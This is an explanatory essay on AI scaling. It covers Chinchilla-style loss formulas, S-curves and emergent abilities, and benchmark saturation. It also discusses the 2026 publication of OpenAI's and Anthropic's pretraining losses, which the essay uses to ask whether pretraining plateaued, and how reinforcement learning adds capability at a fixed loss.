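N_c is a constant fitted to the data. Doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a 5% reduction. The exponent for training compute was even smaller, at 0.050, so halving the loss would take 2^(1/0.050) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. This trend is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, and Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* warns that such lines misleadingly look like progress without diminishing returns.

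Kaplan and colleagues noted that loss must flatten before it reaches zero, but their formula had no floor. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added one. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- **L** is the loss at the end of pretraining.
- **N** is the number of weights, and **D** is the number of training tokens.
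- **E** is the floor, the loss that an ideal predictor would still have because text is partly unpredictable.
- **A/N^α** is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights. The constant A sets its size, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- **B/D^β** is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, with B and β playing the same roles.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so compute is C ≈ 6ND. The formula shows how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. They attributed the difference partly to the earlier team's training schedule, which made shorter runs look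 worse than they needed to.

To test this advice, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. Forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to be 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result.

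The advice held up better than the constants in the formula. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots on a published graph, and found that the reported formula fitted them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants for publication had added to the error.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
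|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

The original constants implied that Chinchilla should have been trained on about 70 tokens per weight, but the corrected ones imply about 20, which is what was used.

### A hundred times the compute

With the corrected constants, the formula gives these losses for Chinchilla and for a model with ten times as many weights and ten times as much text:

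70 billion weights, 1.4 trillion tokens: L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

700 billion weights, 14 trillion tokens: L = 1.8172 + 0.0366 + 0.0324 = 1.8862

The second model uses a hundred times as much compute as the first, but its loss is only 4.4% lower, which reduces perplexity from 7.2 to 6.6. Another hundredfold increase would lower the loss by about 0.04, less than half the reduction from the first hundredfold increase.

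Small differences in loss can matter a lot, though. By the same formula, Gopher's loss should have been about 2.00, only 0.03 above Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla did 7.6 points better on MMLU. (Chinchilla also had a better optimiser and a slightly different mix of text, so the formula may not explain the whole gap.) A hundredfold increase in compute lowers loss by about three times that 0.03 difference, and removes 56% of the loss above the floor, which is the only part that training can remove.

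How much further the loss can fall depends on its floor, which is hard to measure. Correcting the constants raised the estimated floor, E, by 0.12, which is more than the loss would fall with a hundred times the compute. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) states that a forecast becomes less certain the further it goes beyond the trial runs, and that estimating the floor adds to the uncertainty.

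One explanation for the power law is geometric. Suppose a model handles a new sentence by comparing it with similar ones it has seen. If sentences varied in only one way, like points on a line, twice as many examples would halve the distance to the nearest one. If they varied in d independent ways, halving the distance would take 2^d times as many examples, which is already 1,024 when d is 10. Havrilla and Liao, in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, prove a result of this kind, in which the squared error shrinks with the number of training examples n at least as fast as roughly

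n^(−2/(2 + d))

They then trained small language models on web text, database code and simple machine-written stories. The measured exponents were within 0.02 of the predicted ones, and loss fell fastest on the simple stories. If their theory is right, the variety of the data causes the diminishing returns, and a successor to the transformer would have them too.

### Returns have always diminished

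In November 2024 the economist Scott Sumner compared language models to a student of economics. In his Econlib post *the importance of diminishing returns*, he wrote that someone who has absorbed ten well-chosen textbooks knows a lot, and that reading a hundred more would not even double that knowledge. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, agreed that returns diminish but replied that they "have always diminished, right from the start," and that everyone in the field already knew this in detail because developers had used the power laws to plan their models.

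On this view, diminishing returns are news only in a stronger sense, which Gwern's *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* defines as doing worse than the known scaling laws predict. This is a much better test than whether a new model feels disappointing. If a company raises compute tenfold instead of a hundredfold, the loss in the example above should fall by about 0.05 instead of 0.09, and users may well be underwhelmed even though the law has held exactly. Gwern listed other possible causes of disappointment, such as a failed training run, or a model that predicts text as well as expected but does no better on hard questions.

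Outsiders usually can't apply the test, because companies rarely publish the losses of their largest models. Developers also deliberately depart from the formula. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per weight is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use often trains a smaller model for longer, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

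A shortfall also means little if the law was unreliable in the first place. The evidence on this is mixed:

- *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to small transformers trained on particle-physics data. It predicted the losses of five later models to within 1%, using up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit.
- *Skaling* (2026) compared the Chinchilla formula with a newer one on larger runs that neither had seen, and the newer one usually had smaller errors.
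- *InfoLaw* (2026) found that a traditional law was too optimistic at high compute when the training text was of mixed quality and some of it was repeated.
- *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey in which researchers found published scaling laws hard to reproduce, and those from small models unreliable.

The result about repeated text matters most for the claim that progress is levelling off. If a developer runs short of good new text, its models could do worse than a scaling law fitted to fresh text predicts. The cause would be the shortage of data, not a limit on what transformers can learn.

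### From loss to test scores

Few people outside the labs look at loss. They look at the share of questions a model gets right, which can't go above 100%. Test designers commonly model the chance of a right answer with a logistic function:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the ability of the person or model, and b is the difficulty of the question. When θ equals b, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Suppose models gain two units of ability every year, and take one test with questions of difficulty 4 and another with questions of difficulty 8.

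| Year | Ability | Score on the first test | Score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 2 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 2% |
| 3 | 6 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 8 | 98% | 50% |

Scores on the first test rise sharply in years two and three and then nearly stop rising. On the harder test, the fastest gain so far comes in year four. Ability grew at the same rate throughout, so the S-curve comes entirely from the scoring.

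An older forecast from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows the effect of the upper bound. It estimated that raising a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of programs it wrote correctly from about 65% to 75%. A billion dollars would raise this to 80%, and a trillion to only 90%. The returns diminish sharply in percentage points, but the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, grow steadily. They rise from 3 at $100 million to 4 at a billion and 9 at a trillion, so each tenfold increase in budget multiplies them by about 1.3. Better methods had already beaten all of these scores by the time CSET published them.

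A model's loss is related to its test scores, but only loosely. According to *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), two models with the same loss tend to do equally well on tests even if one is larger and the other was trained on more text. As loss falls, scores on some tasks improve smoothly, while scores on others stay flat and then jump, or get worse before they get better.

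### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. These sudden gains in ability look like the lower bend of an S-curve, and raised hopes that more scaling would bring more unexpected abilities.

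In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied that many of the jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. A marker who accepts only a completely correct answer will give it a point with probability p¹⁰:

| Share of digits right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
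| Share of whole answers right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 11% | 35% | 60% |

When a test gives credit only for a fully correct answer, steady improvement in the accuracy of each digit looks like a sudden new ability. LeCun's formula for long answers applies here too, but with accuracy changing instead of length. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities on one large collection of tests appeared under two metrics, neither of which gave partial credit.

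*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that smoother metrics remove some jumps in ability but leave others. When researchers train the same model several times from different random weights, some copies may acquire an ability while the rest do not. The average across copies then rises gradually, even though each copy changes abruptly.

People who use these models often have good reason to prefer the strict metric. An accountant can't use a total with only nine of its ten digits right, so for her the ability appears late and quickly. But the critique implies that a sudden change in the score does not by itself show a sudden change inside the model. The same caution should apply to plateaus, because a score can also flatten while the model keeps improving.

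### When every model scores 90%

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language model benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models score close to the highest level that seems reachable. They call it stagnated if the best models score about the same as each other but well below that level.

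Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the expected noise:

S = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, and SE is the standard error of their difference. Suppose the best model scores 92% on a benchmark with 10,000 questions, and the fifth scores 90%. Akhtar and colleagues treat the 10,000 questions as if there were 100, so that very large tests don't dominate the results. That makes the standard error about 4 points, R about 0.5 and S about 0.78, which they count as high saturation. If the fifth model had scored 82%, S would have been 0.01.

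By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. Tests with more questions were less likely to be highly saturated, as one would expect if saturation partly reflects how finely a test can measure. Keeping the questions secret didn't seem to reduce saturation, although only four of the benchmarks had secret questions.

A saturated benchmark is therefore weak evidence that models have stopped improving. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a multiple-choice test can saturate while the underlying loss is still falling. The highest possible score may also be below 100%. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model will score about 95%. Akhtar and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks in which automatic checks rejected correct solutions to many of the tasks that models often failed.

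Scores that stall well below a test's maximum would be better evidence of levelling off, because models would still have room to improve. Even then, Akhtar and colleagues warn that a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. They mention ARC-AGI among the tests that had stayed unsaturated despite years of exposure, but scores on its newest version rose steeply during 2026.

### One technology after another

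An S-curve can also come from a limit in the technology rather than in the test. A propeller, for example, gets less efficient near the speed of sound however well an engineer shapes it. Progress then continues only if a different technology replaces it.

*Big and Small* (Ekers, 2010) describes the standard example, the energy of particle accelerators. Each design improved exponentially and then reached a limit, but physicists kept introducing new designs. The highest energy available grew by a factor of 10¹⁰ in the 60 years from 1930, doubling about every 1.8 years.

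Curves that each flatten can add up to one that doesn't. Suppose, for example, that three technologies follow logistic curves with a growth rate of r = 1, ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000, and midpoints in years 5, 10 and 15.

| Year | First | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 50 | 6.7 | 67 |
| 15 | 10 | 99 | 500 | 609 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 993 | 1,103 |

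The total grows about tenfold every five years until year 15, although the first technology has almost stopped growing by year 10. Over the next five years the total less than doubles, because there is no fourth technology. A fourth one with a ceiling of 10,000 and a midpoint in year 20 would have brought the total to about 6,100 by that year.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil called this pattern a "cascade of S-curves" and built a general law on it. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a critical account, describes how he began with computer hardware and ended by treating the spread of order as the purpose of technological change. The pattern is common, but nothing guarantees the next curve. The world airspeed record rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes this to a lack of will to pay for something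 faster. Ekers also gives a reason to distrust lists of successes. In his account, which he admits is simplified, fields that stop growing exponentially die out, so anyone who looks only at active fields will find that the next technology always arrived.

In AI, transformers replaced LSTMs in this way. The addition of reinforcement learning may be another such change, and researchers have fitted its gains with sigmoid curves too. A plateau in one method is therefore weak evidence of a plateau in AI. But someone who expects exponential progress to continue should still be able to say what the next method is, or why labs are likely to find one.

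### Why early data cannot locate the ceiling

Even if progress is following a single S-curve, the early part of the curve contains almost no information about how high it will go. For example, two logistic curves that both start at 1 with a growth rate of r = 1 look nearly the same at first, even if one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000.

| Time | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 |
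|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.71 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 17 | 20 |
| 5 | 60 | 129 |
| 8 | 97 | 749 |

At t = 2, the curves differ by only 6%, although one ceiling is ten times the other. Nobody knows the growth rate r exactly either, and a small change in it can hide that difference. With r = 0.97, the curve with the higher ceiling reaches 2.6 at t = 1 and 6.9 at t = 2, almost the same as the curve with the lower ceiling. By t = 5, it has reached 113, while the curve with the lower ceiling has reached 60.

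*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why the ceiling of an S-curve is hard to predict from early data. Early data shows how fast something grows, but the ceiling depends on whatever later slows it down, which has barely begun to act. The paper also constructs curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling. For these curves, even unlimited, perfect early data could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one.

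*The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* shows that, in standard models of epidemics and of products that spread by imitation, nobody can hope to predict the final total until about two-thirds of the way to the moment of fastest growth. Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, found that fitting a curve only to points from before the midpoint can fail completely or give very wide error ranges.

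Forecasts based on S-curves also tend to predict a slowdown too early. Sandberg and colleagues found that fitted curves usually place the inflection point close to the present, whenever the present is. A small dip in the latest data looks like the start of a bend, and when growth resumes, the next fit puts the bend later. They cite a July 2020 paper that predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections, when the real number was at least ten times higher. Forecasts of an imminent peak in world oil production failed for decades, although oil is finite. Astral Codex Ten adds the example of official forecasts that solar power was about to level off. Sandberg and colleagues' warning also applies to AI. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a sigmoid to METR's data and places the inflection point in the past.

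A ceiling could still be close, since the data that fail to establish a ceiling of 100 don't rule one out. Knowing the cause of the slowdown would help, just as knowing how many people are left to infect helps an epidemiologist predict when an epidemic will level off. The Chinchilla formula includes a similar limit, E, but it applies to how well anyone can predict text, and nobody knows how to convert it into a limit on proofs or software.

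For people who don't trust any model of the causes, Astral Codex Ten suggests Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In one version, a trend that has lasted T years continues for at least t more with probability T/(T + t). Counting from 2019, the essay gives a 22% chance that the current trend ends within two years. The answer depends heavily on the starting date, and counting from the first reasoning models in 2024 would give about 50%.

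## Did pretraining reach a plateau?

Lindy's Law applies only to a trend that is still running. By late 2024, many people believed that the oldest trend in language models, better prediction from larger pretraining runs, had stopped. In November, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some employees doubted it was better at coding. Days later, Bloomberg reported that a new version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of the company's hopes. It also described trouble with Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic never released.

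The most quoted support for this idea came from Sutskever, who told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In a talk that December, he said that pretraining as people knew it would "unquestionably end". He argued that computing power keeps growing but "we have but one internet", which is a limit on the supply of text rather than on what transformers can learn.

Altman responded to the reports by saying "there is no wall". No leading company published its pretraining losses, so outsiders could not check either claim. Policy researchers still discussed the reported stall. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) pointed out that governments were writing AI laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs lead to more advanced models, just as that approach "may be hitting a wall".

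### The reception of GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, its largest model so far. Karpathy, who had early access, put its pretraining compute at about ten times GPT-4's. He thought everything about it was a little better, in ways that were hard to point to. He posted both models' answers to five prompts and asked his followers to vote, and they preferred GPT-4's answer on four.

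GPT-4.5 cost developers $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, and the much smaller reasoning model o3-mini easily beat it at competition mathematics. Within two months OpenAI announced that it would stop offering GPT-4.5 to developers. To anyone who already suspected a plateau, this looked like proof, because OpenAI had tried ten times the compute and many users could hardly tell the difference.

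### OpenAI publishes its losses

Outsiders first got numbers on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki (2026) published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI had measured it on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. He published the figures as a first step towards his proposal that AI companies track this measure and use it in shared safety standards.

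overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives rounded figures of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. More points appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column below is e raised to the power of minus the loss, which is the model's average probability for the token that actually came next. (It is a geometric mean, so a few very bad guesses pull it down a lot.)

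| Model | Release | Log-perplexity | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Internal model | Unreleased | 0.732 | 48% |

The increase from 40% to 47% applies to every token, so it compounds over longer text. Over 100 tokens, perhaps ten lines of code, GPT-6.2 Astra would assign the actual text about three million times as much probability as GPT-4 would (e^(100 × 0.15)).

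Pachocki prefers to describe pretraining as training a compressor. This is equivalent to training a predictor, because a program can store a token in −log₂ p bits if a model gave it probability p. GPT-4 would need about 1.31 bits per token for this code and GPT-6.2 Astra about 1.10, so its compressed copy would be about a sixth smaller.

The table also makes GPT-4.5 look less like a failure of scaling. Its loss was 3.7% lower than GPT-4's, while the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that ten times Chinchilla's compute would lower the loss by 2.7%. The comparison is loose, because Chinchilla's loss was on ordinary text. GPT-4.5's improvement was too small for the price, but the comparison gives no sign that it was smaller than a scaling law would predict.

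### A break in February 2026

Two days after Pachocki's post, researchers at METR fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models, joined at whatever date fitted best. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the best date was February 2026:

- before the break, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year;
- after it, the loss fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

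Getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate. The exact ratio is uncertain because the data covered 13 models, at least seven of them from before the break, and METR left the unreleased one out of the fit. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now puts the speed-up at between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

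METR's earlier rate also overstates progress in the middle years. Most of the fall in loss before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the two years from GPT-4 to o3, the loss fell by less than 0.01. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

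So people who saw a stall in 2024 were right about most of the base models OpenAI released, and the stall lasted another year, but any who thought the loss had reached its floor were wrong. The internal model's loss of 0.732 shows that the floor for this code is much lower than GPT-4.5's 0.876, although someone who saw these figures in 2025 could reasonably have guessed that it was just under 0.876. The graph doesn't rule out a floor only slightly below 0.732, such as 0.70.

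Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says the data support his 2025 view that pretraining had become boring but had not levelled off. That view fits 2026 much better than it fits the years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. His best evidence from that flat period is GPT-4.5, which shows that a bigger run still lowered the loss when OpenAI paid for one.

### Reasons to distrust the graph

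Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits its held-out data set is small. If it had only 10,000 tokens, and per-token loss had a standard deviation of 1.5, the average loss would have a standard error of 1.5/√10,000 = 0.015. That is larger than the gap between GPT-4 and o3 but only a tenth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A small test set could therefore hide slow progress during the flat years, but chance alone is very unlikely to have produced the later fall in loss.

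A change of tokenizer is a more awkward problem, because log-perplexity is an average per token and so depends on how many tokens the text is cut into. If a model's total loss on a file is 900 and the file has 1,000 tokens, the loss per token is 0.90. If the same file is cut into 1,300 tokens and the total loss is still 900, the loss per token drops to 0.69. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects to comparing companies by loss per token because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI.

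OpenAI moved to a tokenizer with about twice as many entries when it released GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures don't correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer tokens for the same text, which raises the loss per token. If OpenAI made no correction, GPT-4o was probably a better predictor than its 0.904 suggests, and progress stalled slightly less than it appears. The tokenizer changed in 2024, so it cannot explain a fall that began in 2026.

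Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model of AI agents, worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but accepts that it is possible. The choice of test could produce such an artifact. OpenAI measured the loss on code, and recent models are trained with more emphasis on code, so they might have become better at predicting code but not text in general. Raschka gives the share of code in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous decisions that pretraining now involves. OpenAI's recent models may also have written some of the test code, which should make it easier for closely related models to predict.

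The best evidence is in Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion weights. He measured their base models' losses on web text, on code and on a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for their different tokenizers. The three losses were strongly correlated, so models that predicted code well generally predicted web pages well too. Ivanov concludes that choosing code as the text on which to measure loss matters little. His result makes Ord's worry less likely to be right but doesn't settle it, because a single company could still have shifted towards code in 2026 more sharply than the makers of these models did. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the same curve for ordinary prose.

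### Anthropic's curve

For two weeks, all of this evidence came from one company. Then Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the losses of Anthropic's models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argues that loss has serious drawbacks as a basis for the limits Pachocki wants, so he had no obvious motive to make OpenAI's graph look good.

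The levels are not comparable. As Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains, each company uses its own data and its own units, and only the shapes of the curves can be set side by side. 机器之心 lists these points among others:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
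| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic also had a flat stretch, but it was much shorter. The loss fell by an average of 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then by 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the internal model, about twice as fast. This may overstate the change, because it compares a release date with the date of an unreleased model. Techkoll reports that METR also sees a speed-up at Anthropic in 2026, though a less clear one than at OpenAI. Techkoll attributes part of the difference to the period before 2026, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was relatively flat.

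Two companies with different data and tokenizers have now reported faster falls in the same year. A flaw in OpenAI's test set could not have caused both. But the sevenfold jump occurred only at OpenAI, so it needs an explanation specific to OpenAI.

### Time is not compute

Pachocki's graph plots loss against date, not compute, so a flat stretch could mean either that OpenAI used much more compute with little improvement or that it did not use much more. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, as we would expect if they all started from the same base model or close variants of it. If so, these three of the 13 points provide little more evidence about the returns to scale than a single point would.

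In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the leading explanation is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. The post criticises METR for leaving this explanation out. The timing fits, because METR's break is in February and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. The explanation also fits what Google said during OpenAI's flat years. When Gemini 3 came out in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited better pretraining for much of its improvement and said there were no walls in sight.

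If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future than either of METR's rates. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.15 in about three years and eight months, an average of 0.041 a year. In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. Starting from the internal model's 0.732 in November, OpenAI would reach that range in about two and a half to four months at METR's later rate, but in nine to fifteen months at the long-run average.

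The rival explanation is that the methods are improving faster, perhaps because AI now does some of the research. Pachocki writes that a "similar avalanche" of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that he expects AI to contribute to the discoveries. The speed-up at Anthropic partly supports this explanation, because no one has reported a two-year failure there.

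Raschka asks for a graph with training compute instead of the date on the horizontal axis. If OpenAI had mainly been catching up on scale, the models from before and after the break should lie near one curve, with the newer ones further along it. If OpenAI had found better methods, the newer models should lie below the curve, with a lower loss for the same compute. The graph would not show whether those methods had arrived all at once after a delay, so OpenAI would also have to say when it developed them. It would also help to know when each base model finished training, since a company may release a model long afterwards.

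Neither company has published that graph, but Anthropic has released part of what it would show. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable anywhere at the time, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used far fewer, according to 机器之心. That limit is roughly 170 times what Chinchilla, a 2022 model, used (about 6 × 10²³). Outsiders had generally assumed the runs were larger. Kaplan attributes the progress mainly to algorithms, which have improved so quickly that training compute is now a poor guide to what a model can do. The falling loss at Anthropic therefore seems to come more from better methods than from scale. A scaling law fitted to one method cannot predict such gains, because a better method changes the law's constants.

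### A faster fall without a jump in ability

OpenAI's loss curve does not closely match its models' abilities, which rose quickly while the loss was flat. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress on three of four measures sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024. When the loss later began to fall quickly, progress on the broad measures did not speed up again. METR sees no break in the trend in early 2026 in its own capabilities index or in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

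METR expected a break there because it thinks base-model loss is at least partly connected with intelligence. In a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well the base model predicts and in how effectively the finished model uses many output tokens. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from better use of tokens until 2025 and more from better prediction since then. Both would raise benchmark scores, so the scores could keep climbing steadily while the source of the gains changed. METR calls this only a possible explanation, and notes of this kind get less review than its reports.

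It would also explain why both sides of the 2024 argument felt events had proved them right. One side was looking at OpenAI's pretraining, which had stalled, and the other at what the models could do.

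## How far can reinforcement learning and longer reasoning go?

While the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models was flat, most of their improvement came from compute used for reinforcement learning and for longer reasoning. Both methods became public with o1 in September 2024. OpenAI released graphs showing that o1's score on a hard mathematics contest rose with more compute for reinforcement learning, and also with more time for the finished model to think.

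### Sixteen attempts at one problem

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers compares a model's attempts with each other. In a typical set-up, which Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the model writes 16 solutions to the same maths problem and a program checks the final answers. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Each attempt then gets a score called its advantage:

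advantage = reward − average reward of the 16 attempts

If four of 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25. The training program makes the tokens in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong solutions less likely. Nobody has to identify which steps helped. Over thousands of problems, habits such as checking an intermediate result become more common because they appear more often in correct solutions.

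If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, only 1.6% of groups of 16 will contain a right answer. The method therefore works best on problems a model can already solve some of the time.

Longer thinking needs no further training. A company can simply allow a longer chain of thought, or more attempts and a vote among them.

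### Equal loss, unequal ability

The cleanest evidence of what these methods add comes from Anthropic's post of December 2026, in which Kaplan published ability scores alongside the losses. The scores are on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 lists these among others:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
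| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Kaplan concludes that a low loss indicates a model's likely minimum capability, but not its maximum. The last two rows suggest that this still held in 2026, because Fable 5.1 gained almost five points in about two months while the loss hardly changed.

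The comparison covers everything that happened after pretraining, not just reinforcement learning. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its models are related. AI Futures Project, an outside group, guesses in *Making sense of OpenAI's models* that the reasoning models are base models trained further on automatically graded problems and high-quality examples. The reasoning models also think for longer when they answer. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so comparing models from the same company is more reliable than comparing models across the two.

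Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 126 on the original index and Claude Fable 5, released more than three years later, a score of 162, so a gain of 22 points is clearly large. It is hard to say how large, because the two versions of the index do not match exactly. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the size of a point depends on modelling assumptions and a step at one end of the scale need not equal a step at the other.

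Pretraining still matters. Pachocki writes that the other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. This is compatible with Kaplan's figures if reinforcement learning achieves more when it starts from a better base model.

### Progress at a fixed loss

Ivanov put a number on how much models improve when their base models do not. For his 19 open-weight reasoning models, he fitted

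ECI score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c measures how much newer models gain over older ones whose base models predict text equally well. It is estimated at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models of the reasoning era gained 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss is estimated to be 52% as fast (6.9/13.3), with an interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov applies this to Pachocki's proposed limits and concludes that, if the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress.

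The past trend may well not hold in future, as Ivanov himself says. The models span only 18 months, and he left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it did not fit on his machine. Restricting the sample to one developer can change the estimate considerably, though it stays within the error bars. If regulators capped loss, companies would also put more money into everything other than lowering loss, so the past trend would no longer apply.

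The 52% also can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone, because the release date stands in for every change other than the base model's loss. Those changes include better fine-tuning examples, longer thinking, and practice on tasks that resemble the benchmarks.

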